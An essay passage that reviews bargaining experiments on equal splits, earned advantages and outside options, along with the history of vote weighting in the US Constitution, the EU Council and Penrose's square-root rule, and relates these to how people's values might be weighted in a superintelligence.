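In the last version, the players divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other. They could divide the chips equally, which would give them 60 cents and 30 cents, or divide the money equally, at 40 cents each. All ten pairs chose equal money. Nydegger and Owen had expected equal chips, because in Nash's theory the scale of each person's payoffs is arbitrary, so doubling one player's payoffs should not affect how they divide the chips. Each pair also gave up money for the sake of equality, earning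 a total of 80 cents instead of the 90 cents from equal chips or the $1.20 from giving every chip to the 2-cent player.

### Equal chances or equal money

A dollar may matter more to one student than to another, so these results were not a clean test of Nash's theory. The economist Alvin Roth and his colleague Michael Malouf avoided this problem in a 1979 experiment by having players divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, and the two players' prizes could differ. If they failed to agree, neither got anything. Each player could only win their prize or get nothing, so their share of the tickets measured how well they had done on a scale from their worst outcome to their best, however much they liked money. Range normalisation puts people's preferences on the same kind of scale.

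*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reviews the results of experiments in which players at separate computer terminals exchanged typed messages without knowing who their opponents were. In one game, two players divided lottery tickets that determined each player's chance of winning their own prize, which was $1.25 for one and $3.75 for the other. A 50–50 split gave both the same chance of winning, while a 75–25 split in favour of the player with the smaller prize gave both the same expected winnings, about 94 cents. Eight pairs in which each player knew only their own prize divided the tickets almost equally. In the 11 pairs in which both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 35 more tickets than the other on average, compared with the 50 more needed to equalise expected winnings.

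Roth and Malouf found much the same in a new experiment in which some pairs bargained over chips worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other. When both players knew this, 37 of their 41 efficient agreements fell in the range from an equal split of the chips to an equal split of the money. When each player knew only the value of their own chips, pairs mostly agreed on 50 chips each. They did so even in games where one player could gain two chips for every chip the other gave up, although Nash's solution would have given them 75 and 37.5 chips.

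The players seem to have looked for equality in something they could both see, though not in just any number. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes an experiment in which players bargained over lottery tickets for prizes stated in chips. Players who knew how many chips the other could win, but not what those chips were worth, ignored the difference in chips and split the tickets about equally. The lecture notes *Behavioural Economics* explain these results with a shared ranking of ideas about equality, in which equal money came first, then equal tickets, then equal chips.

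Equal tickets favour the player with the larger prize and equal money favours the player with the smaller one, so each can ask for the division that suits them and call it equal. Anyone weighting people's values for an AI faces a similar choice, since range normalisation resembles equal tickets and equal shares of resources resemble equal money.

Players cared less about equality when it would only have wasted tickets. In another game that Roth and Malouf report, one player could take up to 60 tickets and the other up to 30, and neither limit depended on what the other player took. Seventeen of 19 pairs agreed on 60 and 30, and only one agreed on 30 each.

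### Keeping quiet about the prize

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tried to separate the effects of what each player knew. One player could win $20 and the other $5. An equal split of the 100 tickets would give them expected winnings of $10 and $2.50. The $5 player would need 80 tickets for both to have expected winnings of $4.

The result depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. Agreements clustered around 50–50 when that player didn't know them, and moved more than halfway towards 80–20 when the player did. In one condition, only the $20 player knew both prizes, and the $5 player knew that. According to *Behavioural Economics*, the $20 players usually refused to reveal their prize. Many $5 players typed that they suspected unfair treatment, but most of them settled for half the tickets.

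Many pairs failed to agree at all, although almost any agreement would have been better for both players than nothing. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the percentages:

| Who knew both prizes | Failed to agree when both players knew who knew what | Failed to agree when players were unsure what the other knew |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
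| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

The worst result came when only the $5 player knew both prizes. That player had a good argument for 80 tickets, but the $20 player, who did not know the other prize, may have seen the request as merely greedy.

This suggests a problem for equal weighting even among people who want to be fair. A government that secretly expected enormous gains from a superintelligence would have the same reason as the $20 players to keep quiet. Other governments might suspect this and ask for more to compensate, and if they guessed wrong, the talks could fail.

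### Learning what to expect

Roth and Schoumaker suspected that information about prizes mattered because it changed what players expected each other to accept. To test this, they had 30 students play 25 games each, with a prize of $40 for one player and $10 for the other. In two groups of ten, the students unknowingly played their first 15 games against a computer. It pushed one group towards an equal split of the tickets, and the other towards 20 tickets for the $40 player and 80 for the $10 player. The third group played only against one another. In the last ten games everyone played against people, and each player could see how their opponent had behaved in games 11 to 15.

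When pairs reached an agreement in the last ten games, the $40 player got an average of 50% of the tickets in the group trained on equal tickets, 27% in the group trained on 20–80, and 43% in the untrained group. These differences did not shrink noticeably over the ten games. Each trained group failed to agree in 9 of its 50 games, compared with 15 in the untrained group, but that difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Training on equal tickets worked more uniformly, while some pairs in the 20–80 group went back to splitting the tickets evenly.

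Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, found that some divisions were easier to sustain than others. They ran 21 groups of 12 students. In each game, player I and player II claimed lottery tickets without knowing the other's claim. The rules allowed player I at most 10 tickets and player II at most 5, and the more one player took, the less was left for the other. After ten practice games against computer opponents that moved towards one of four divisions, each group played 40 games among themselves:

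| Division the group trained on | Player I | Player II | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tickets | 4.1 | 4.1 | No |
| Equal fractions of each player's maximum | 6.8 | 3.4 | Roughly |
| Largest product (Nash's solution) | 8.4 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Largest total | 9.9 | 2.1 | No |

The equal-ticket split did not last because players could gain by moving away from it. Claims slightly over the limit still had some chance of success. Against opponents who claimed about 4.1 tickets, player I did best by claiming about 4.6 and player II by claiming about 4.0, so their claims gradually moved apart. In the five main groups that trained on equal tickets, player I ended up claiming between 6.4 and 7.2 tickets, about twice as many as player II. Seeing on the computer which claims would do best may have encouraged these players to chase small gains, but claims moved in the same direction in five other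 groups without this help.

This is weaker evidence against equality than it seems. Students switched between the two roles, so over a session any of the four divisions would have treated them all about equally. Splitting the tickets equally would have given them an average of 4.1 tickets per game, while maximizing the total would have given them 6. They had little reason to defend a division that made each game equal but left everyone poorer. Someone who is always in the weaker position, as citizens of a poor country might be in a bargain over AI, would have more reason to defend it.

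Binmore and colleagues also asked the students afterwards what amount would be fair for each player. The median answer in each group closely followed what that group had ended up doing. If player I's typical final claim was one ticket higher in one group than in another, the median amount considered fair was also about one ticket higher. Individual answers varied much more. About 35% of the 252 students thought people ought to "play fair" in such a situation, and the rest thought it acceptable for people to use whatever bargaining power they had.

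The students' ideas of fairness seem to have adapted to the outcome more than they shaped it. If that happened with AI, people who had lived under equal weighting for a while might come to see it as fair, which would help it last. But they might get used to unequal weighting just as easily.

### Ten cents of conflict

Players in these experiments could learn over many games what others would do. Parties who bargain only once have to rely on what seems obvious, and this may fail when they want different outcomes. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford et al., 2008) reports a game in which two players try to choose the same label, X or Y. When matching on either label paid both players $5, two players picked at random would match 64% of the time. When each label paid a different player $5.10 and the other $5, the rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from flipping coins.

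The players failed to match for different reasons depending on how much money was at issue. With ten cents at issue, players who stood to earn more from X were less likely to choose it than players who stood to earn less. With $1 or $5 at issue, most players chose the option that paid them more. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising all the payoffs helped players coordinate on a label when the payoffs were equal, but not when each option favoured one of them.

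Schelling expected better results because, as *Focal Points and Payoff Information* (2019) explains, he thought rational players would accept the smaller share if failing to coordinate would cost them much more than giving way. Two people who stand to lose $5 over a difference of ten cents are in this position.

Perhaps an X on a screen is just a poor reason to give way. In a 2013 experiment that Isoni and colleagues describe, players faced something more like a territorial dispute. Two discs lay on a grid with a base for each player. Players claimed discs without talking, and if both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. In some games each player had one disc near their base, and in others the positions gave no such hint. The table gives the share of the available money that players could expect to earn:

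| Values of the two discs | One disc near each base | No such hint |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

Closeness helped even when the discs had somewhat different values, but it did almost nothing when one was worth ten times as much as the other. Conflict over who gets more seems to harm coordination more than inequality does. In a later game, the same player got much more than the other, such as 17 against 4, whichever way they coordinated. These pairs coordinated better than pairs whose members preferred different outcomes, though not as well as pairs with equal payoffs.

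Having people agree before they know who will benefit, as Yudkowsky suggests for CEV, might not avoid the conflict, which persisted under similar uncertainty in a 2019 experiment with discs. Some players knew that one disc was worth more to them than the other, but not which one. They still claimed the nearer disc less often than players whose discs had equal values. Players who knew only their own values claimed the nearer disc less often than players who knew everyone's.

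In a 2014 version of the experiment, players had 90 seconds to make and revise claims that both could see, which changed what they looked for. They rarely left a disc unclaimed, and among the divisions that used every disc they tended to choose the least unequal. Closeness mattered mainly when an exactly equal division was impossible. Even then, according to an American Economic Association summary, both players in many pairs claimed the most valuable disc and waited for the other to back down. When players could talk, equality thus influenced them more than an arbitrary cue did. This is encouraging for equal weighting, since governments bargaining over an AI would certainly talk.

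Even a chance difference between players can make them less likely to claim equal shares. In a 1992 experiment, pairs of players could divide £10 if they held four aces between them. The aces were dealt at random, so neither player had earned them. When each player had two aces, 95% claimed £5. When one had three aces and the other had one, only about half of the players in each position claimed £5. A third of the players with one ace claimed £2.50, in proportion to their cards. Only 12% of those with three aces claimed the matching £7.50, while 24% claimed £6. An earned difference might be expected to have a larger effect.

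### From two players to billions

Two players dividing a dollar can both see what an equal split is, and they have equal power because either can leave the other with nothing by refusing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or reject it, in which case both get nothing. Average offers are usually 40–50%, often with many proposers offering exactly half, and responders often reject offers below 20%. Many people will therefore give up money to block a division they dislike. But people left out of negotiations over AI receive no offer to reject, so they can't block a division in this way.

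These players also divided the money between themselves, so they did not have to decide who should share it. Two governments that did the same would each take half the influence over a superintelligence, however many citizens they had. The experiments therefore support equal shares between negotiators more than they support equal weighting of persons.

The players were also mostly students who had much in common. A 2014 experiment with American and Indian participants offered three ways to coordinate, one equal and two unequal. When nothing else stood out, players chose the equal option most often. Indian participants were more likely than Americans to follow a cue that made an unequal option stand out, while Americans responded more when the equal option stood out. Negotiators from around the world might therefore disagree about which option is obvious. In another study, however, pairs of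 people deciding together followed focal cues more often than individuals did, which is weak evidence that governments, which also decide in groups, would follow them too.

Splitting equally also cost the players little in most of these games. *Focality and Equality Efficiency Tradeoffs in Bargaining* observes that in earlier experiments, with few exceptions, the equal split also gave the players the most money in total. In the paper's own experiment, players face choices such as 50 each, or 120 for one and 40 for the other. The equal split there reduces their combined earnings from 160 to 100. Nydegger and Owen's students were willing to give up money for equality, but the amounts were only cents.

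These differences don't all make equal weighting less likely. The chip players had 12 minutes to agree, but governments could negotiate for years, exchange inspectors and trade concessions on other matters. Governments could also look for agreements that gave several parties most of what they wanted, which is impossible when two people divide a dollar.

But choosing a unit should get harder with more people. Nydegger and Owen's students could all measure their shares in cents, and every pair agreed on equal amounts. Roth's players had only two obvious ways to split equally, and they still disagreed. The values of billions of people have no common unit, and the people bargaining over them would know far less about what each share was worth to the others than a player with a $5 prize who had learned that the other player's prize was $20.

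## Bargaining experiments in which one side has earned more or can walk away

The students in most of those experiments had not earned the money they divided, and they got nothing if they failed to agree. In a bargain over a superintelligence, some parties would have built much of the system, and some might be able to finish it without the others. Economists have tested both advantages in the laboratory, usually one at a time.

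### Earning an advantage

In *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness*, Hoffman and Spitzer (1985) compared players who got a stronger position by luck with players who won it in a game of skill. In their experiment three years earlier, one student in each pair, chosen at random, could take about 80% of the money without the other's consent, but many pairs still split the full amount equally.

According to Anbarci and Feltovich's *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017), favoured students used their advantage only if they had won it and the instructions made clear that using it was acceptable. The instructions mattered more than winning the game. Even when both conditions held, favoured students got less on average than they could have taken without an agreement. They bargained face to face and had to sign a record of the agreement with the other student, so embarrassment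 may explain some of their generosity. The directors of a leading AI company would probably be less embarrassed, since their lawyers and shareholders would tell them that using their advantage was acceptable, or even their duty.

Karagözoğlu and Riedl (2015), in *Performance Information, Production Uncertainty, and Subjective Entitlements in Bargaining*, avoided this problem by having 174 pairs bargain anonymously by computer. The players took a quiz of 16 general-knowledge questions, then acted as department heads sharing a salary budget, which was larger if their combined score was higher. They had ten minutes to exchange offers, and if they failed to agree, neither earned anything from the budget. Some pairs learned which of them had done better, though not by how much. For some pairs there was also a 75% chance that the budget's size had nothing to do with the quiz. The results, leaving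 out pairs who tied on the quiz, were as follows:

| Did players know who had done better? | What determined the budget | Better performer's average share | Exactly equal agreements | Average time to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Mostly chance | 50.2% | 74.4% | 269 seconds |
| No | The quiz | 51.1% | 67.7% | 271 seconds |
| Yes | Mostly chance | 54.8% | 13.9% | 395 seconds |
| Yes | The quiz | 55.0% | 8.6% | 494 seconds |

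Once players knew who had done better, they stopped treating the equal split as the obvious answer. Exactly equal splits fell from 55 of 77 agreements to 8 of 71, but the better performer's average share rose only from about 51% to 55%.

Before bargaining, the players privately stated what they thought a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. When the budget depended on the quiz and players knew who had won, the better performers thought they should get 62%, while the worse performers thought the better ones should get 53%. The average agreement fell between these figures. Only 4 of the 152 pairs failed to agree, so the conflict mostly just delayed agreement. One participant, who had not learned the quiz result, thought an arbitrator would award them 99.6% of the budget. This participant got 81% after bargaining for 598 of the 600 seconds.

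Adding chance did little to weaken these claims. Better performers still thought they should get 59% even when the quiz probably hadn't affected the budget. If the leaders of an AI project felt the same way, telling them they had mostly been lucky would not persuade them to accept an equal share.

The players also had no figure for how much more one of them had contributed, whereas a government that had paid 90% of a project's costs would have one. In 2005, Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl used the same story of two department heads, but gave them stated claims to a salary budget that turned out to be too small to pay both. The claims still influenced the opening offers, the length of the talks and the final division. Investors in an AI company might likewise bargain from the shares they were promised, even after everyone accepted that the company could not honour them.

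### What each side gets if talks fail

Nash's theory makes a precise prediction when players have different disagreement points. Suppose two people can divide £10, and if they fail to agree, one gets £4 and the other gets £2. Agreement creates an extra £4. If they value money in proportion to the amount, they should split this extra £4 evenly, which gives them £6 and £4. In general, if a and b are the two players' disagreement payoffs as fractions of the total, the first player's share should be:

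(1 + a − b) / 2

An extra £1 in a player's own disagreement payoff should therefore raise their share by 50p, and an extra £1 in the other player's should lower it by 50p. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested this with disagreement payoffs drawn randomly from 5% to 45% of the total. Players responded only about half as much as the theory predicts. In the £10 example, the players would get about £5.50 and £4.50 instead of £6 and £4.

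For their 2017 paper, Anbarci and Feltovich had 176 students earn their disagreement payoffs by spending five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers, for 15p a string. Some got shorter strings and so tended to earn more, but nobody told them this. Pairs then bargained over £10, either by each making a single claim at the same time or by exchanging offers for up to two minutes. In about a quarter of pairs, one player had earned more than £5 and so would lose money by accepting an equal split.

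| | Single claims | Exchanging offers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that agreed | 62% | 80% |
| Exactly equal agreements, neither player has over £5 | 54% | 42% |
| Exactly equal agreements, one player has over £5 | 5% | 8% |
| Response to disagreement payoffs, neither has over £5 | 25% of prediction | 68% of prediction |
| Response to disagreement payoffs, one has over £5 | 72% of prediction | 87% of prediction |

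The last two rows cover only pairs that agreed. The equal split was fairly robust as long as both players gained from it, even when one gained much less than the other, but it almost disappeared when it would cost one of them money. Among pairs who exchanged offers in that situation, the response was close enough to the theory's prediction that the difference could be due to chance.

These results look encouraging for two governments of unequal strength, if neither expects to get more than half without an agreement, but much less encouraging for equal weighting of persons. The threshold is half in these experiments because two people are sharing. If 8 billion people share equally, it falls to one eight-billionth, and anyone who could expect more than that without an agreement is in the position of the student who had earned more than £5. Dana, with her 30% chance of winning the race, is far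 above the threshold unless she is easily satisfied.

The size of a player's advantage seems to matter more than whether the player earned it. Anbarci and Feltovich mention a later experiment by Feltovich in which players responded slightly more to earned disagreement payoffs than to random ones.

The higher failure rate in the 2017 experiment is fairly easy to explain, because the players had less to lose. Their disagreement payoffs together averaged about 69% of the total, so a pair that failed to agree lost only the other 31%, while the department heads lost everything. The students exchanging offers also had two minutes rather than ten, although most of those who failed to agree had stopped making offers well before the end. A safe alternative can therefore make an agreement both less equal and less likely.

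### Threats to leave

An outside option is an alternative that a player can choose to leave for, whereas players get a disagreement payoff only if talks collapse. The difference matters because a threat to leave is credible only if the player would do better by leaving than by staying.

Suppose two players would otherwise split some money evenly, but one can leave and take 30% of it. If the 30% is treated as that player's disagreement payoff and the other player's is zero, Nash's theory gives the first player 65%. In a second theory, an outside option matters only if a player would use it. The other player can then ignore the threat to leave, because nobody who is getting 50% would leave for 30%. If the outside option is worth 60%, the other player has to offer at least 60%, but not the 80% that Nash's theory gives. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested both theories in 1989, and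 the second fitted the results better.

On this theory, the equal split holds as long as both outside options are worth less than half. In a two-party deal, a company with a distant chance of building a superintelligence could not get a larger share by threatening to leave, while a company with a 60% chance could get only enough to keep it from leaving. But under equal weighting of persons, the threshold is again one eight-billionth, and even the distant chance would be worth more than that to anyone who is not easily satisfied.

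Weaker parties may also refuse the share that theory predicts they will accept. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, found that players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and that players with one seemed to expect this. Bargaining was often inefficient. Poor countries might similarly hold out for more influence over an AI than their power alone would get them, but this would help them only if the other parties needed their agreement.

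### Disagreement about what people deserve

The better performers and the leaders of AI projects can claim a larger share only because many people think contributions should count for something. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) tried to measure how many people think so. They gave 96 students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each to invest. Luck determined whether a student's investment doubled or quadrupled. Pairs of students then pooled their investment income, and each student proposed how to divide it, knowing that at most one proposal would take effect.

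Suppose Ada invests 200 kroner at the high rate and Bo invests 100 at the low rate. Ada produces 800 kroner and Bo produces 200. The study considers three views of how they should divide the 1,000 kroner:

| View | What it rewards | Ada | Bo | Estimated share of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing | 500 | 500 | 43.5% |
| Liberal egalitarian | The amount each chose to invest | 667 | 333 | 38.1% |
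| Libertarian | Everything each produced | 800 | 200 | 18.4% |

Cappelen and colleagues had to estimate these shares with a statistical model, because most students kept more than any of the three views would justify. On average, a student offered the other 27% of the money, and 31% of proposals left the other student with nothing. The estimates suggest no view had a majority, and two randomly chosen students would share a view only about 37% of the time.

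Each view suggests a different way to weight people's values in an AI. A strict egalitarian would give everyone the same weight. A liberal egalitarian might give extra weight to people who chose to put in money or effort, but not to people who happened to be born near Silicon Valley. A libertarian might weight people by what they contributed, however they became able to contribute it, which would be stake weighting. More of these students supported equal weighting than either alternative, but 56.5% held a view that would allow some inequality.

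Later studies use "meritocratic" for a view similar to liberal egalitarianism. *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour* describes meritocrats as people who accept unequal earnings only when they reflect differences in performance. People outside Norway hold this view too, but it is more common in some countries than in others. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that even Americans and Norwegians differ significantly over what is fair when they face identical choices, though not over how much efficiency matters.

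The largest study of this kind, *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), had more than 65,000 people in 60 countries make real decisions about money for others, with nothing to gain themselves. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that Norway and China were at opposite ends of the range. *Luck or merit?*, an AlphaGalileo release about the version published in September 2026, reports that people were on average more willing to accept inequality based on work than inequality based on chance. But most people in China and India opposed redistributing wealth that others had gained by chance.

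Equal weighting therefore can't rely on the same argument everywhere. Someone could tell a meritocrat that the leading AI projects owe much of their position to luck, such as being founded in a country with plenty of investors. Many might accept this, since Almås and colleagues found that people around the world believe luck does more than merit to create inequality. But in China, which has some of the leading AI projects, people who agreed might not see luck as a reason to share.

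The people with the most influence over AI may also be unusually sympathetic to rewarding performance. In *Attitudes to inequality*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) report that people in richer countries hold more meritocratic views, as do richer people within a country. Most AI investors and executives are rich people in rich countries.

All of these studies are about money, and people may think differently about influence. Someone who thinks a better worker deserves a larger bonus can still believe that both workers should have one vote each. Equal votes have not always been the rule, though, and some countries used to give extra votes for property or education. Influence over a superintelligence would resemble both money and a vote, since it could determine who gets the galaxies and how people live together. Supporters of equal weighting would benefit from presenting this influence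 as a vote, while investors would probably prefer to describe it as a return on their money.

### Fairness that suits oneself

People also tend to prefer whichever principle benefits them. The department heads all answered the same question about a neutral arbitrator, but when they knew who had done better and the quiz determined the budget, the better performers' answers gave better performers about 9 percentage points more than the worse performers' answers did.

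Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed in 1995 how reading facts in one's own favour can prevent agreement. Pairs of students read documents from a real lawsuit about a traffic accident, then took opposing sides and tried to negotiate a settlement. If they failed, they paid legal costs and a judge's decision set the payment. When students learned their side before reading the documents, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same facts and incentives, but students who already knew their side seem to have read the facts in its favour.

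This supports Yudkowsky's idea of agreeing on a procedure early. It is also more encouraging than the disc experiments, in which uncertainty about who would benefit did not remove the conflict. But a government already knows how many citizens it has and roughly how its AI projects compare with others, so it might sincerely believe that population, or investment, is the only fair basis for weights. Publishing more figures on each party's contribution might not help, since each could read them in its own favour. Agreeing on the weights before any party has a clear lead could limit this bias, but it may already be too late.

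### Votes and coalitions

If the parties settle such a dispute by accepting unequal voting weights, the weights may matter less than they appear to. If three delegations have 45, 45 and 9 votes, and a proposal needs 50, any two can pass it, so the delegation with 9 votes is as useful a partner as either of the others. But if partners shared influence in proportion to their votes, it would get only about 17% of the influence it and a larger partner won together.

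In laboratory experiments published in 2005, Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and Massimo Morelli found that a theory based on which coalitions could win predicted bargains better than the rule that partners share in proportion to their votes. Players who made proposals had an advantage, but it was smaller than the theory predicted, because their partners rejected very small shares.

Delegates who bargain can therefore have equal power without equal votes. A weighted sum involves no coalitions, so someone with 9 of the 99 units of weight counts a fifth as much as someone with 45. People who compromised on unequal votes would need to know whether the AI would use bargaining or a weighted sum.

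Whether a strong alternative helps a party also depends on how many parties must agree. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) studied groups that divide a sum by voting, where talks may collapse if a proposal fails. It predicted that a player who would receive more if talks collapsed can expect a better outcome when everyone has to agree, but can end up worse off under majority rule. Experiments with groups of three supported these predictions.

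Suppose three players are dividing 100 points, and if talks collapse, one gets 50 and the others get 10 each. If all three must agree, the player with the 50-point fallback can reject any smaller share. If a majority is enough, the other two can divide the points between themselves, each getting more than 10, and leave that player with nothing. The University of Nottingham explains in its summary of the research that parties who would get a lot if talks failed are likely to be excluded, because winning their support takes a larger share.

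Majority rule could thus help a large coalition of ordinary people and weaker governments impose equal weights on a powerful minority. But the strong player in the experiment cannot leave with 50 points once the other two have agreed, whereas a leading AI project that lost a vote on the weights might ignore the result and keep building.

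## Federations: votes by population or equal votes for each state

When states form a union, they have to decide how many votes each one gets, and any state that could manage outside the union can bargain over the answer. They can allocate votes by population, which makes citizens roughly equal, or give every state the same number. The United States, the European Union and India have all fought over this choice, and the stakes were much higher than in the bargaining experiments with students.

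### Philadelphia, 1787

In 1787, delegates from twelve of the thirteen American states met in Philadelphia to revise the Articles of Confederation, which gave each state one vote in Congress. Virginia, the largest state, proposed a legislature with two chambers, with votes in both based on either the number of free inhabitants or each state's financial contribution. New Jersey proposed keeping a single chamber with one vote per state. At the first census, in 1790, Virginia had about 748,000 people and Delaware had 59,000, so equal votes for each state gave a person in Delaware almost 13 times the weight of a person in Virginia.

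Delaware's legislature had forbidden its delegates to give up the equal vote. One of them, Gunning Bedford, warned that small states might look for a foreign ally if the large ones broke up the confederation. Some Pennsylvania delegates had wanted the large states to deny the small ones an equal vote in the convention itself. Virginia's delegates talked them out of it, fearing a quarrel that would wreck the talks.

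On 16 July the convention adopted a compromise in which seats in the House of Representatives would follow population and every state would have an equal vote in the Senate. Five state delegations voted for it, four voted against, and the Massachusetts delegates split evenly. Going by the 1790 census, the five states in favor had about 1.2 million people and the four against had 1.5 million. If votes had been weighted by population, the compromise would probably have failed.

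The small states also protected their equal vote in the Senate from later amendment. Two days before the signing, the delegates changed Article V, which sets out how to amend the Constitution, to guarantee that no state would lose "its equal Suffrage in the Senate" without its consent. Ordinary amendments need the approval of three-quarters of the states, but any single state can refuse to give up its equal vote. Lawyers disagree about whether three-quarters of the states could get around the guarantee by repealing it first and then changing the Senate, and nobody has tested this.

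Equal representation of states in the US Senate has remained in place despite large shifts in population. California now has about 39.4 million people and Wyoming has 588,000, a ratio of 67 to 1. The 26 least populous states have about 18% of the population and elect 52 of the 100 senators.

### Counting people who could not vote

The delegates also had to decide whether enslaved people would count towards a state's seats in the House. Delegates from the states with the most slavery wanted to count them in full, and several northern delegates wanted to leave them out. The convention settled on counting three-fifths of them, a fraction taken from a 1783 proposal for dividing taxes among the states. In that debate each side had argued the opposite position, because a higher count meant higher taxes for a state.

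Virginia had about 455,000 free and 293,000 enslaved people in 1790, so its population under the three-fifths clause was about 631,000. Pennsylvania had about 433,000 by the same count. Congress allowed one seat for every 33,000 people, so Virginia got 19 seats and Pennsylvania got 13. If only free people had counted, both states would have had 13 seats at the same rate.

The three-fifths clause gave enslavers extra weight for the people they enslaved, who got no vote from it. The extra weight applied in the House and in presidential elections, since each state's number of electors depends partly on its House seats. Weighting governments by population in a bargain over AI could have a similar effect. A government that did not let its people choose its delegates would still get weight for every person it governs, and could use that weight against them.

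The slaveholding states lost this advantage through defeat in a civil war, not through bargaining. Congress then required most of them to ratify the Fourteenth Amendment before it would seat their representatives again. From 1868, the amendment counted every person in full, apart from some Native Americans. But equal counting did little for Black southerners, who had no means of enforcing it. From about 1890, southern states stopped most of them from voting, which gave white southerners even more extra weight per voter than the three-fifths clause had. The amendment provided for reducing the House seats of states that denied men the vote, but Congress never used this penalty.

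### Equal districts and an unequal Senate

The U.S. Constitution divided House seats among the states by population but did not require districts within a state to have equal populations. By the early 1960s, the Georgia district that included Atlanta had 824,000 people and another Georgia district had 272,000. Alabama's legislature had not redrawn its own districts since 1901, although the state constitution required it to do so every ten years. Jefferson County, with 635,000 people, elected one state senator, and so did Lowndes County, with 15,000. Voters in the large districts could hardly fix this by voting, because any change needed the approval of legislators who owed their seats to the old districts.

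In 1964, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Wesberry v. Sanders* that congressional districts within a state must have populations as nearly equal as practicable. In *Reynolds v. Sims*, the same year, it applied a similar rule to both chambers of state legislatures, writing that "legislators represent people, not trees or acres." Defenders of unequal districts had pointed to the US Senate as a model. The Court replied that the Senate came from a bargain among states that had considered themselves sovereign, whereas counties had never been independent. This explains why the Senate exists, but it is a weak argument that the Senate is fair. The Court had no power to change the Senate anyway, because the Constitution requires that each state have equal votes there.

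On the day it decided *Reynolds*, the Court also struck down a plan that Colorado's voters had chosen. The plan, which gave thinly populated areas extra weight in the state senate, had passed in 1962 by 305,700 votes to 172,725, with a majority in every county. Voters had also rejected a rival plan that would have based both chambers on population. Even people who stood to gain from equal weights did not necessarily want them in both chambers, at least when they could have them in one.

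Many politicians resisted equal districts after the Court imposed them. In 1965 and again in 1966, most US senators who voted supported a constitutional amendment to let states use districts of unequal population for one chamber of their legislatures, but they fell short of two-thirds. The difficulty of amending the Constitution thus preserved equal districts, just as it preserves equal votes for states in the Senate.

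### Votes in the European Council of Ministers

The European Union passes most of its laws through the Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers represent their governments. Votes in the Council have never followed population alone. In 1958, West Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal from the Commission, which drafts European laws, needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg had far more votes per person than West Germany, but it could never decide whether such a proposal passed, because every other country had an even number of votes and their total could never be 11.

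The Treaty of Nice, negotiated in 2000, gave Germany, France, Britain and Italy 29 votes each, and Spain and Poland 27 each. Germany had about 82 million people and Poland had 38 million, so a Pole counted for about twice as much as a German. The Treaty of Lisbon replaced these votes with a double majority. Most proposals now need the support of 55% of the member states, together containing 65% of the Union's population. Blocking a proposal on the population test takes at least four states, so the three largest cannot do it alone.

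Poland objected during the 2007 negotiations over Lisbon. Its own share would barely have changed, from 7.8% of the votes under Nice to 7.7% under weighting by population, but Germany's would have nearly doubled, from 8.4% to 16.6%. Poland demanded votes in proportion to the square root of each country's population, under the slogan "square root or death". This would have given Germany 1.47 times as much weight as Poland, compared with 1.07 times under Nice and 2.16 times under weighting by population. Like Evelyn in the Arbital thread, Prime Minister Jarosław Kaczyński wanted to count people who did not exist. He argued that Poland would have had 66 million people if not for the Second World War.

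Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, threatened to start the treaty talks without Poland. Poland then gave up its demand for square-root weights in return for a delay. The double majority took effect in 2014, and until 2017 any government could still ask for a vote under the Nice weights. The new rule was a real move towards weighting persons equally, though each state kept an equal vote in the 55% test. Governments agreed to it through bargaining, even though each could veto the treaty. They had a strong interest in keeping the Union working, and Poland had more to lose from isolation than from a smaller advantage.

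### Penrose's square-root rule

The Polish proposal suited Poland, but it also had a serious argument behind it. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, published the idea in 1946 as a way to weight countries' votes in an assembly of nations. He wanted every citizen to have the same chance of deciding the outcome when each delegate casts their country's votes as a bloc.

Suppose a country votes yes or no on a proposal, and its delegate then follows the majority. Consider one voter and n others, where n is even, and assume that each of the others votes as if by tossing a fair coin. The voter is decisive only if the others split exactly in half. There are 2ⁿ equally likely ways for them to vote, and the number of ways to split evenly is n! / ((n/2)!)². With four other voters, for example, 6 of the 16 possible ways are even splits, so the chance is 37.5%. For large n, a standard approximation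 for factorials gives:

chance of being decisive ≈ √(2 / (πn)) ≈ 0.8 / √n

A voter in a country four times as large therefore has half the chance of being decisive at home. To make up for this, the country's delegate needs twice the chance of being decisive in the assembly. If everyone votes, the figures for four countries are as follows:

| Population | Voter's chance of deciding the national vote | Square-root weight | Population weight |
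|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,253 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 million | 1 in 2,507 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 million | 1 in 3,760 | 3 | 9 |
| 16 million | 1 in 5,013 | 4 | 16 |

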